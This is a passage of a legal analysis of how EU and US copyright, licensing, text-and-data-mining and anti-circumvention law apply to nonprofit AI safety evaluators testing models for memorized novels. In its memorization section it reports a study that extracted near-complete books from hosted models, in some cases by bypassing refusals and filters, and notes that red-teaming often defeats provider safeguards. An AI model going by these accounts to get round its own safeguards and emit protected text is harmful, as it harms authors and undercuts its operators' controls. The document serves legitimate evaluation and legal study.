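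The right to test also does not clearly include a right to publish. Article 8 otherwise leaves trade secret and contract law intact, so a confidentiality clause might be enforceable even if a ban on testing is not. Chambers notes that unpublished weights and evaluation data can qualify as trade secrets if they have commercial value and the company takes reasonable steps to keep them secret.

#### An open-weight model with use restrictions

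Many open-weight licenses forbid particular uses. Henderson and Lemley cite a license from the OpenRAIL family, which combines open access with responsible-use rules. It prohibits using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". An evaluator testing whether the model gives dangerous medical advice has to use it in a way the license forbids. A term in a Stable Diffusion license is less of a problem because it prohibits spreading false information "with the purpose of harming others", and testers don't have that purpose.

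*SAS Institute* suggests that if the license permits the evaluator to run the model and its code, a limit on purpose cannot prevent the evaluator from studying the code. The developer might answer that its rule restricts outputs, not testing. A court could reconcile these positions by enforcing the rule against ordinary users but not against evaluators running genuine tests.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that permissive open-source licenses conflict with the acceptable-use policies that developers attach to models. It argues that the rights granted by the Apache License 2.0 are too broad to leave room for limits on use. An evaluator should therefore check which document governs the download before assuming that a restriction applies.

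The source of the download also matters, because Article 5(3) requires a right to use the copy, though not a purchase. The developer's official download provides that right under the license, but leaked weights do not.

### Copying to study a program in the US

The American rule comes mainly from two cases about video games. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a license. It bought a console and several games, decompiled the games' code and worked out what a cartridge needed to run on the console. Sega sued over the copies Accolade made in the process. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the copying was fair use because decompiling was the only way to reach the unprotected ideas in the code and Accolade had a legitimate reason to look for them.

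In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix made software that ran PlayStation games on a Macintosh. Its engineers repeatedly copied the program built into Sony's console and observed how it worked with their own software, but the finished product contained none of Sony's code. The Ninth Circuit found fair use again and rejected Sony's argument that Connectix had made more copies than it needed. This helps evaluators, who may load the same program thousands of times.

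These copies are called intermediate copies because they are used to make the final product but do not appear in it. An evaluator's report is less like the original program than a competing game or emulator is, so the evaluator's argument against market harm should be at least as strong. Compatibility does not have to be the reason for copying, and looking for a dangerous flaw is plausibly a legitimate one, though *Sega* and *Connectix* do not bind a court in Massachusetts.

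Fair use may also require a lawfully obtained copy. In *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), the Federal Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted that reverse engineering can be fair use but refused to excuse Atari's copying of code it had obtained from the Copyright Office by making a false statement. An evaluator with leaked weights or code might face the same objection.

### Licenses that ban reverse engineering

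Neither *Sega* nor *Connectix* decided whether a license could prohibit the copying. *Enforcing Reverse Engineering Prohibitions in Shrink- and Click-wrap Licenses* (Coats, Cooper and Shean, 2003) describes reverse engineering as a long-accepted practice in the software industry that courts had upheld as fair use. The article is about a case in which a party lost that freedom under a contract.

The legal question is whether federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, a claim under state contract law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a buyer had put telephone listings from a compact disc online in breach of a license that banned commercial use. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the Seventh Circuit enforced the license, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. American developers can therefore argue that a license can restrict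 the use of weights even if copyright does not protect them, and *Ryanair* supports a similar argument in the EU.

#### *Bowers v. Baystate*

Harold Bowers sold a toolkit for computer-aided design. The terms packaged with the software, known as a shrink-wrap license, prohibited reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, obtained copies of the toolkit and then released a product with many of the same features.

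In 2003 the Federal Circuit upheld Bowers's contract claim. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Reaffirms Copyright Does Not Preempt Contract Claim* reports that the court applied the law of the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, and found that copyright law did not preempt the claim. The majority reasoned that a contract claim, unlike an infringement claim, requires an agreement. According to WilmerHale's *Shrink-Wrap Licenses and Reverse Engineering*, the court treated the ban on reverse engineering as enforceable under Massachusetts law despite its earlier ruling on the subject.

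Judge Dyk dissented on preemption. He argued that a state could not let copyright owners abolish fair use by putting a black dot on each copy of a work, and that a shrink-wrap license buyers cannot negotiate has much the same effect. His argument applies well to AI licenses, which developers publish to everyone on identical terms.

Gomulkiewicz writes in *Fostering the Business of Innovation* that most scholars have preferred the dissent but courts have followed the majority, and he thinks the courts were right.

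#### *Davidson v. Jung*

In the Eighth Circuit case *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* (2005), a group of programmers had created a free alternative to Battle.net, the online service for Blizzard's games. They recorded the messages that the games exchanged with Blizzard's servers so their own server could communicate the same way. Blizzard's license and terms of use prohibited reverse engineering, and players had to click "I Agree" to install the games.

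The court held that copyright law did not preempt Blizzard's contract claims. According to Mondaq, it found that the claims did not restrict rights given under federal law. The programmers were pursuing interoperability, which Article 6 of the EU directive protects from contract terms. They also lost on a separate claim under the ban on breaking digital locks.

#### Decisions that favor users

American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides contract terms. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit held that copyright law overrode a Louisiana statute that allowed software licenses to ban decompilation. Henderson and Lemley find that the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, are more willing to override contract claims that create rights similar to copyright. An evaluator's position may therefore depend on where the developer sues.

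Breaching a license also does not always infringe copyright. Henderson and Lemley explain that a developer can sue for infringement only over limits tied directly to the copyright permission it grants. The developer can enforce other promises, if at all, through contract law, which does not provide the statutory damages available for infringement.

### How far the EU advantage extends to safety testing

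The EU's narrow right to run and observe a program is firmer than fair use because a license cannot remove it. The advantage is smaller for other kinds of testing. The table assumes that copyright protects the software, that the evaluator has a lawful copy, and that the license bans the test.

| Test | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Running prompts through a local copy | Article 5(3) probably permits it and the ban is void | Any necessary copying is probably fair use, but the ban may be enforceable |
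| Recording the model's internal activity as it runs | Same | Same |
| Retraining the model to see whether its safeguards can be removed | Article 5(3) does not permit alteration | Possibly fair use, but the ban may be enforceable |
| Decompiling code to look for safety flaws | Article 6 does not apply, and Article 5(1) covers only error correction | Probably fair use, but the ban may be enforceable |

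The first row may not cover every evaluation, because Article 5(3) applies to tests that a user runs to determine the "ideas and principles" behind the program. An evaluator who discovers that a filter checks only for English words has found such a principle. But if the evaluator reports only that a model gave harmful answers to 14 percent of prompts, the developer could object that a score is not an idea or principle.

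That objection is probably too strict. Testers infer how a program works from its outputs, and recital 14 of the directive describes the right broadly as one to "observe, study or test the functioning of the program". The national court in *SAS Institute* had asked specifically about tests that compared two programs' outputs or checked a program's data against official records. The Court of Justice gave one general answer and did not exclude those tests. Still, an evaluator would be wise to write down what it hopes to learn about how the model works before it starts testing.

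Retraining, or fine-tuning, is a more serious gap because safety evaluators use it to test how easily someone could turn a safeguarded model into a dangerous one. If the weights are a program, fine-tuning alters it, and the copyright owner controls alterations. The license may solve the problem. Under Meta's Llama 3 license, for example, users own the modifications they make, subject to Meta's rights in the original.

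Decompilation for safety has the weakest protection in the EU. Article 6 would help an evaluator that needed to connect its own testing program to the developer's software, but the evaluator could not then use what it learned to look for flaws or publish the details. Fair use does not limit the purpose of decompilation in this way, so an American evaluator is better off if its license does not ban decompilation. This difference matters less for open-weight models, because their loading code is often available as source code and does not need to be decompiled.

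### The non-profit's software claims in Berlin and Boston

In step (a), the non-profit tests a hosted model and has no copy of it, so the provider probably has no copyright claim over its software in either city. The Berlin evaluator cannot count on Article 5(3) and Article 8 to override the provider's ban on testing, and in Boston fair use is not a defense to a contract claim.

In step (b), the Berlin evaluator should download the open-weight model from its official source and accept the license to gain the right to use a copy. The evaluator can then run the developer's code and study how that code works, even if the license bans testing. The same right applies to the weights if they are a program. If they are not, the developer has no software copyright in them but might enforce the ban as a contract, following *Ryanair*. The license might also specify California law, and the directive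 does not say whether Article 8 overrides that choice.

The Boston evaluator has a good defense against an infringement claim because the weights are probably unprotected and its copies of the code are probably fair use. It may not even need the developer's code, since users can often run released weights with other software, as Henderson and Lemley note. But if it clicks to accept a license that bans testing, *Bowers* suggests that the ban is enforceable. *Bowers* is the Federal Circuit's view of First Circuit law, so it does not bind a Massachusetts court, but it is a close precedent and the developer would probably cite it.

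The evaluator could avoid agreeing to the ban by downloading a copy that circulates without terms. The evaluator would then have no license from the developer, and would depend entirely on the weights being unprotected or its copying being fair use. In Boston, it is safer to choose a model whose license allows testing. In Berlin, the evaluator can accept a license with a ban and still be confident about testing the code, though not the weights.

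## Copying protected works for tests and publishing what the model produced

In steps (b) and (c), the non-profit copies 200 novels, tests whether a model repeats them and publishes some of the results. One of the EU's two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) probably covers most of the copying, but neither covers publication. In the US, fair use might cover both the copying and the publication. The closest precedents are two appeals court decisions about scanned books.

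### The EU exceptions for text and data mining

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), the information that mining generates can include patterns, trends and correlations. These are the main terms of its two TDM exceptions, which are in the title on *Measures to adapt exceptions and limitations to the digital and cross-border environment*:

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
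| Who may copy | Research organizations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose of the mining | Scientific research | Any |
| Source | Works to which the user has lawful access | Same |
| Keeping the copies | For research, including checking results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining requires |
| Opt-out by the right holder | No | Yes |
| Contract terms that forbid the mining | Unenforceable | May be enforceable |
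| Computer programs | Not covered | Covered |

Neither article limits how much of a work the user may copy. Germany's general research exception allows copying at most 75 percent of a novel, but its TDM exceptions allow a complete copy.

The last row matters to an evaluator who wants to analyze a model's code as data. Article 3 does not limit the rights in the software directive, so even a university has to rely on Article 4, which lets the developer opt out.

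#### Research organizations

Under the directive's *General provisions*, a research organization is a university, a research institute or any other entity whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. It must also be not-for-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public interest mission that a member state recognizes. An organization does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results.

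The Berlin non-profit can meet this definition without being affiliated with a university. But if its founding documents commit it to campaigning for AI regulation and it tests models only occasionally, a publisher could argue that research is not its "primary goal" and that it is therefore not a research organization. To counter this, it should name research as its main purpose and publish its methods. Section 60d of the German copyright act, which implements Article 3, also covers individual researchers with non-commercial purposes, so the three staff members could also argue that they are covered as individuals.

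A commercial auditor that pays profits to its owners does not qualify. It could work with a university, because recital 11 of the directive lets research organizations rely on private partners for the mining (Arthur Cox, 2020). But Rosati warns that AI developers could use such partnerships to escape opt-outs, and a court that shared this concern might look closely at an auditor's partnership too.

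The work must also be scientific research. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the preamble to another EU law, the Data Governance Act, covers research regardless of the institution's structure or funding, but excludes work a company does to develop or improve products. If a court applied the same distinction, an independent study of a released model would count as research, but a test that a developer commissioned to improve its next model might not. The Commission has proposed a definition of scientific research for EU data protection law, which could also guide copyright courts.

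#### Lawful access

According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive*, lawful access includes subscriptions, open access licenses and content freely available online. Buying the novels should satisfy this condition. At €10 each, 200 of them would cost €2,000.

For other material, the condition can be a serious obstacle. Szkalej (2025) argues in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining* that the condition forces researchers to ask permission to access data, which may make the exception unusable. An evaluator who wants to test a model on a private archive of medical images, for example, has no right under Article 3 to see the archive.

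#### Opt-outs

A right holder must use machine-readable means to opt out of Article 4 for a work that is online. For other works, a contract or a unilateral declaration is also enough under recital 18. Penguin Random House began printing a reservation in its books in 2024, so a commercial auditor that buys these books probably cannot rely on Article 4 and needs to get a license or choose other novels.

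Courts disagree about what counts as machine-readable. Rosati reports that courts in Amsterdam and Hungary pointed in 2024 to robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which parts of a website to avoid, while a Hamburg court thought ordinary sentences were enough. The appeal court in the Hamburg case disagreed that ordinary sentences were enough.

### Whether querying a model counts as mining

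A script that sends questions to a hosted model and calculates how often it refuses fits the definition of TDM, since it analyzes digital text automatically to produce information. Such a test rarely needs a TDM exception, though, because it usually copies nothing that requires one. The exceptions also don't give anyone a right to use the provider's service.

The definition matters when a model's answer contains a passage from a novel, because saving the answer copies the passage. If software records and scores the answers, the evaluator has a good argument that this copy is part of the mining. Someone who reads the answers and pastes the interesting ones into a document is not using an automated technique.

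A test that uses novels as questions is a harder case. For example, an evaluator might give a model a chapter and ask it to identify the murderer. The score is information about the model, not the chapter, so a publisher could argue that nobody has mined the novel. A memorization test is closer to the definition because it measures the correlation between the novel's text and the model's output. ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies of sciences, insists that scientific TDM is distinct from training generative AI. If courts adopted that distinction, comparing texts to produce a finding would count as scientific TDM.

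### *Kneschke v. LAION*

LAION is a German non-profit association that publishes datasets for AI research. While building a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions, it downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website and used software to check whether it matched its description. The agency's terms banned automated downloading, and Kneschke sued LAION.

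The Hamburg District Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. It relied on the research exception and suggested that the agency's ban was probably a valid opt-out from the general exception. Rosati criticizes the ruling for not examining in detail whether LAION was a research organization and for treating TDM and AI training as the same thing.

On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal and held that both exceptions applied. The ban did not count as an opt-out because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could reliably interpret a reservation in ordinary language. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the court judged this by the technology available at the time of the download. Current language models can read terms of service easily, so a written ban may be effective under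 Article 4 against an evaluator that copies a website today.

The judgment answers several questions that the Berlin non-profit would face:

- Compiling a dataset with new filtering methods is applied research, and the exceptions cover this preparatory work.
- Donations and outside funding do not make an organization commercial, and neither does later commercial use of its open dataset.
- Free computing power and a $5,000 payment did not give a company decisive influence over LAION. Nor did the fact that some members worked for large technology companies.
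- TDM is not confined to finding hidden information. Automatically comparing an image with its description was enough.

The court also applied the three-step test. It found that a dataset for internal analysis did not compete with the photographer's sales and that the copying was technically necessary. An evaluator who copies novels onto a secure computer could argue the same. On the third step, the court also considered the possibility of opting out, which exists only under Article 4, so that reasoning supports copying under Article 3 less directly.

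Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* reports that the court counted both creating and publishing LAION's dataset as scientific research. The case is a weaker precedent for publishing a test set that contains passages from novels, because that gives readers the protected text, while LAION's dataset contains links to images rather than the images themselves.

The judgment is not final. dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reported a hearing at Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 3 September 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for the court's decision. The court could also refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. If possible, the Berlin non-profit should wait for the decision before copying the novels.

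### *Like Company v. Google*

A Hungarian news website run by Like Company reported that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), when a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarize the article, it added a 25-meter pool and critics who feared for the dolphins, neither of which was in the original. Like Company sued under the separate EU right of press publishers rather than under copyright.

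In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised that Article 4 generally permits copying to train a language model and that the three-step test does not require a different result. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, however, and warned that some of his views on these points are provisional. If Article 4 covers copying to build a commercial model, it should also cover copying to test one.

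The opinion also affects where evaluators get their material. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that Szpunar does not treat access as lawful when it comes through obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (online collections of unlicensed books).

Szpunar distinguishes facts from expression in chatbot answers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he considers that an answer may infringe if it recognizably reuses an article's form of expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original. He also considers how the chatbot reached the article, for example by bypassing a paywall. Rijo reports that paraphrasing does not automatically make an answer lawful, though Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary infringed. An evaluator that publishes a model's invented facts therefore faces little legal risk from the publisher, but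 one that publishes a close retelling of an article cannot rely on different wording as a defense.

The judges are still deliberating. The European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars, has urged them to be cautious.

### US cases on copying books to analyze them

The United States has no copyright exception for text and data mining, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, has twice approved copying millions of complete books for search.

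In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), university libraries had pooled digital copies of more than ten million books that Google had scanned for them. Users could search the full text, but for protected books the results showed only the page numbers and how often the search term appeared. The court held that full-text search was transformative, required complete copies and did not replace the books. It also held that lost licensing income counted as market harm only if the use substituted for the books.

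In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), Google also displayed text from the books. Its search results showed up to three "snippets" from a book, each usually an eighth of a page. Google permanently hid one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. After weeks of searching, the plaintiffs' researchers had obtained at most 16 percent of a book, in scattered pieces. The court found fair use, largely because these limits prevented users from assembling a substitute for the book.

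The Boston evaluator's memorization test resembles HathiTrust's search tool because a program compares complete novels with other text and produces numbers, and nobody reads the novels. The evaluator should also adopt similar security measures, since the Second Circuit considered in both cases whether hackers could release the books. These decisions do not bind a Massachusetts court, but they are closer to the evaluator's project than the recent rulings on AI training, because the copying in those cases was meant to produce information about the books.

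The EU and the US therefore reach a similar result for a non-profit's private copies. A commercial auditor is better protected in the US, where publishers cannot opt out of fair use.

### How much of a book models reproduce

Earlier tests of Llama 3.1 70B showed that an open-weight model can store nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another. Companies that host their models train them to refuse requests for protected text and also add filters, and these measures might prevent extraction.

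Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether these safeguards worked. They tried to obtain whole books from four hosted models and compared the output with the originals. Their score, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book that appears in long, almost exact stretches of the output, so chance matches of common phrases do not count. These were the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

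| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the testers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. Newer models have replaced all four. *Harry Potter* is an extreme case because copies and quotations are all over the internet, and models reproduce most books much less well.

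The study illustrates the legal problem for evaluators. A score of 95.8 percent means the researchers' computers held an almost complete new copy of the novel, and the researchers could not have measured the failure of the safeguards without producing that copy. A test that stopped after a few pages would involve less copying, but it might fail to distinguish a model that can reproduce only a famous opening from one that has stored the whole book.

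### Whether the model itself contains copies

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London disagreed about whether a model contains copies of protected works. Their reasons matter to evaluators because anyone who downloads weights that contain a novel also copies the novel.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German collecting society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs that ChatGPT had repeated in response to simple prompts. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the memorized words were "often close to 100%", and the Munich Regional Court treated the stored lyrics as reproductions. OpenAI argued that the text and data mining exception covered these copies. The court disagreed because copies that remain in the finished model are no longer used for analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) emphasizes that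 the court still accepted the exception for training that does not lead to memorization.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered whether Stable Diffusion, an image model, was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its training claim because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The judge accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but held that a model is not one if it has never stored or reproduced the works.

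The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had evidence that the model had produced specific lyrics, while the evidence before the London judge indicated that the model did not store the photographs. Either court could therefore find that one model contains *Harry Potter* and that another contains no protected works. The English decision also has no authority in Berlin.

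The Berlin evaluator is at risk under the Munich ruling when it downloads an open-weight model, but the court's reasoning also offers it a defense. OpenAI lost its text and data mining argument because the stored lyrics served no analysis. The evaluator wants to analyze the stored text, so copying the weights is a step in the mining.

The publisher's best reply is that access to an infringing copy is not lawful access. The evaluator can answer that it bought the novels and that, unlike a shadow library, the developer's official download page is not an obviously illegal source. The evaluator also cannot know which novels the weights contain until it runs the test. No court has ruled on this argument, which would be much weaker if the weights had been leaked.

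### Responsibility for outputs that a tester provokes

A developer accused of reproducing a protected work can blame the person who wrote the prompt. OpenAI did this after the *New York Times* filed examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles. In 2024, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts and "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It also said that the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts and that the prompts included parts of the articles. The newspaper replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

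The complaint raises two separate issues, whether a model has stored an article and who made the new copy. Storage does not depend on how hard the article was to extract, although output that took many attempts is weaker evidence of it. Who made the new copy may well depend on the prompt.

The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the song lyrics because ordinary, simple prompts had produced them. Szpunar would hold a chatbot provider responsible if the use is inherent in the provider's business model or if the provider lacks credible and effective measures against that use. Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that users, not providers, are responsible for outputs.

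Evaluators are in an awkward position under all of these approaches, because red-teaming often involves defeating the provider's safeguards. Under Szpunar's approach, a provider with good safeguards could escape responsibility for the output, which would give a publisher more reason to pursue the tester. In the US, *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) held that customers who pressed "record" on a remote video recorder, not the cable company that owned it, made the copies. By analogy, an evaluator who requests a chapter of a novel may be the one who copies it.

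However, a copy can still be lawful even if the evaluator is responsible for it. The Berlin evaluator can argue that saving the output is part of its text and data mining, and the Boston evaluator can argue that it is fair use. Testers should record the exact prompts and the number of attempts to support their findings and show that they copied for testing. They should also keep these outputs off public pages, because publishing them needs a separate legal basis.

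### Printing excerpts in a report

Testers don't need a copyright exception to report that a model reproduced 70 percent of a novel, because that is a fact. But readers may reasonably want an example, and publishing even a short one can require an exception. In *Infopaq*, the Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words may be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation.

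In the EU, the best basis is quotation under Article 5(3)(d) of the 2001 directive, which Germany has enacted in section 51 of its copyright act. The directive sets these conditions:

- The public already had lawful access to the quoted work.
- The report names the source and author, unless this is impossible.
- The quotation follows fair practice.
- It is no longer than its purpose requires.

In *Pelham*, the Court of Justice added that anyone who quotes a work must intend to enter into a "dialogue" with it. It described quotation as using an extract to illustrate an assertion, defend an opinion or allow an intellectual comparison. In *Spiegel Online*, it required the quotation to be secondary to the quoter's own statements.

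An evaluator who prints two sentences from a novel beside the model's output is illustrating a claim and inviting a comparison. A publisher could object that the report is about the model, not the novel. That objection has some merit, but the claim that the model has stored the novel's text is also a claim about the novel. The evaluator should write a sentence or two of analysis for each excerpt so that the quotation is secondary to the analysis. A twenty-page appendix of raw output would not meet that condition.

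Germany's general research exception does not cover public posting. A state that enacted more of the directive's wording could let non-commercial evaluators publish extracts that explain a finding. An auditor that sells its reports would still need the quotation exception, which is also open to commercial users.

American law reaches a similar result with fewer conditions. *Campbell* protects the report's criticism of the model, and the excerpts are justified for the same reason as the copies made for the test, because no other text would prove the report's point. The snippets in *Google* also suggest that short, scattered excerpts do not harm the market for a book. Fair use does not require attribution, but omitting it would make the report less useful and might count against the evaluator.

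### Publishing the test set

The TDM exceptions limit the rights to copy works and extract data, but not the separate right of communication to the public, so they allow an evaluator to make a test set but not to post it. Rosati observes that the EU exceptions do not cover passing on the copies or communicating the results. The exclusion of results affects evaluators only if their results include protected text.

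In Germany, section 60d lets researchers with non-commercial purposes share their copies with a specifically limited circle of people for joint research, and with individual third parties who check the quality of the research. They must end this access when the joint research or the check is finished. Unlike section 60c, section 60d does not limit sharing to 15 percent, so a reviewer could examine all 200 novels. But someone who reads the report two years later cannot simply download the files to repeat the test.

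Quotation does not solve the problem for most test sets. Suppose the evaluator samples twenty passages from each novel, each consisting of a 50-token prompt and the 50 tokens that follow it in the book. That is about 1,500 words per novel, or only 1.5 percent of a 100,000-word book. But the whole set contains about 300,000 words from 200 authors and hardly any commentary, so a German court would probably not regard it as a series of quotations.

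In the US, the same set has a reasonable chance of being fair use. It reveals much less of each novel than the 16 percent the researchers obtained in *Google*, no one would read it in place of the novels, and publication lets others check a claim about a company's product. It would be easier to defend if no two passages were adjacent. Fair use becomes much less likely if the set covers every page, because anyone could then reassemble the novels.

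#### Replication without the passages

Like LAION, evaluators can publish where to find the text instead of the text itself. The Berlin non-profit could release its software, a list of novels and editions, and the position and score of each passage. It could also publish a hash of each passage, which is a short code computed from the text. Someone who owns the same edition could then recompute the code to confirm that they have the right words.

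This lets another research group repeat the test, but the group has to obtain 200 novels, possibly in editions no longer on sale, and small differences in punctuation or scanning can change the results. If its country has a narrower research exception, or if the group is a commercial auditor facing opt-outs, it may be unable to make the same copies. A developer can then dispute the findings, and few people will be able to check who is right.

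Alternatively, the evaluator could keep the passages and run the test on models that other people nominate. Article 3 allows it to store the novels for further research and verification. But outsiders would have to trust its scores, and charging for tests could weaken its claim to be non-commercial.

Withholding the passages does have one scientific advantage. Developers collect training text from the internet, so a later model might learn a published test set. A high score would then show only that the model had seen the test. Many evaluators keep some questions private for this reason. For memorization tests, a private set shared with a few reviewers may be better science than a public one, but the evaluator should be free to choose.

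Anyone can publish passages from novels whose copyright has expired, so the non-profit could use them to demonstrate its method openly and report only scores for the protected books. The older novels cannot replace the protected books, because old classics appear on many websites and models are likely to have memorized them better than recent novels.

### The non-profit's copies and publications in Berlin and Boston

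The Berlin evaluator should buy the novels and rely on section 60d, the German research exception for text and data mining (TDM). It can copy each book in full, even if the publisher has printed a reservation of rights inside. It can probably also scan printed books. The definition of TDM refers to digital text, but the exception covers copies made for mining, and the Hamburg appeal court accepted preparatory copying. The encrypted e-books raise a separate problem under the rules on technical locks.

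If the evaluator saves the model's answers automatically and stores them with the novels, its legal position in step (b) is good, though the Federal Court of Justice might change the law in December. Downloading the weights is the least certain part. For step (c), the evaluator can print short, attributed excerpts as quotations. It should share the passages only with named reviewers and publish the list of editions, positions and hashes.

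No statute specifically addresses the Boston evaluator's activity, but *HathiTrust* gives it a strong argument for copying the novels, and *Google* supports printing excerpts. It can also consider posting the sampled test set, which its counterpart in Berlin should not do. The risk is considerable because a mistake could expose it to statutory damages on all 200 novels. German courts base damages on the owner's loss, the infringer's profit or a reasonable license fee, so a similar mistake in Berlin would probably cost less per book.

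An evaluator that posts from Boston may still be subject to European law. If the website addresses readers in Germany, a novelist could claim that the evaluator made her text available to the public there, and fair use would be no defense under German law. Conventus Law reports that the Munich chamber that decided *GEMA v. OpenAI* later applied American law to training in the United States by Suno, an American AI music company, rejected fair use, and ruled against the company. The chamber based its jurisdiction over that training on a special rule for collecting societies, which an individual novelist could not use. A Boston evaluator that wants to publish for an international audience would be safer releasing the list of positions and hashes, as in Berlin, and giving the passages to reviewers on request.

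## Technical locks and the exemptions for breaking them

The Boston non-profit has a good fair use argument for copying 200 novels, but publishers sell some of them only as encrypted e-books. If it removes the encryption, it faces a separate claim under section 1201 of the US copyright statute, and fair use may not be a defense to that claim. The exceptions to section 1201 form a closed list, much like the EU's list for copying, and an American evaluator may fit none of them even if fair use protects its copying.

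In the EU, a researcher often has a right to the text behind a technical lock but must ask the right holder to open it. The rules for locks on software are looser.

### What section 1201 forbids

Congress added section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It contains three bans:

| Provision | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1201(a)(1) | Circumventing a lock that controls access to a protected work | Decrypting an e-book |
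| 1201(a)(2) | Supplying tools or services designed mainly to circumvent access locks | Publishing a decryption program |
| 1201(b) | Supplying tools or services designed mainly to defeat locks that restrict copying or other uses | Selling a program that removes a copy limit |

Section 1201 does not forbid the act of bypassing a lock that only restricts copying. Ordinary infringement law covers that act, so fair use is available. This gap rarely helps with e-books, because their encryption usually stops anyone from opening the file without approved software.

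A lock "effectively controls access" if, in ordinary operation, a user must apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumvention includes decrypting a work, or avoiding, removing or disabling the lock, without the owner's authority. Buying a copy does not give the buyer that authority. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit rejected the argument that people who buy a DVD may decrypt it.

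### The permanent exemptions

The statute itself contains several exemptions. Three of them look useful to evaluators:

| Exemption | What it permits | Main obstacle for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering, 1201(f) | Bypassing a lock on a program to make an independently created program work with it | Looking for dangerous behavior is not interoperability |
| Encryption research, 1201(g) | Bypassing encryption to study its flaws, after a good-faith attempt to get permission | The research must be about the encryption, not the text behind it |
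| Security testing, 1201(j) | Testing a computer or network for security flaws with its owner's or operator's permission | A provider may refuse permission, and bias may not be a security flaw |

An evaluator that runs an open-weight model on its own computer can give itself the permission that the security testing exemption requires, but it must still be looking for a security flaw. The exemptions for encryption research and security testing also apply only if the conduct breaks no other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

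None of the three lets an evaluator decrypt a novel to find out whether a model has memorized it.

### Temporary exemptions and the encrypted novels

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the Federal Register (2024), supporters must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works during the next three years. The first rulemaking, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

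These exemptions cover only the act of circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains that the Librarian cannot lift the bans on supplying circumvention tools. A researcher may therefore be allowed to break a lock but not to publish the program that breaks it.

One current exemption covers good-faith security research on programs that run on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. A tester who buys the device does not need the manufacturer's consent.

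Another covers TDM of electronic books. The conditions, which the U.S. Copyright Office set out in 2024, include these:

- A researcher at a nonprofit, accredited university or college does the work, or directs a student or IT employee of the institution to do it.
- The institution owns the copies or has a license with no time limit.
- The purpose is scholarly research and teaching, and people look at the text only for that purpose.
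- The institution keeps the collection secure and limits access to its own researchers and those of similar institutions.

The Boston non-profit does not meet the first condition. It could ask a university to buy the e-books, decrypt them and run the memorization test. The university could give the scores to the non-profit's three staff members, but they could not open the collection themselves.

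*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Office accepted in its October 2026 notice that eligible researchers may bypass locks "to compile AI model training data sets". A publisher might object that testing a model is not TDM, but if the exemption covers preparing text to train a model, it should also cover comparing that text with a model's output.

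### Penalties

Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Statutory damages are $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If the Boston non-profit decrypted 50 e-books and a court counted each decryption as one act, it would owe between $10,000 and $125,000, even if its later copying was fair use.

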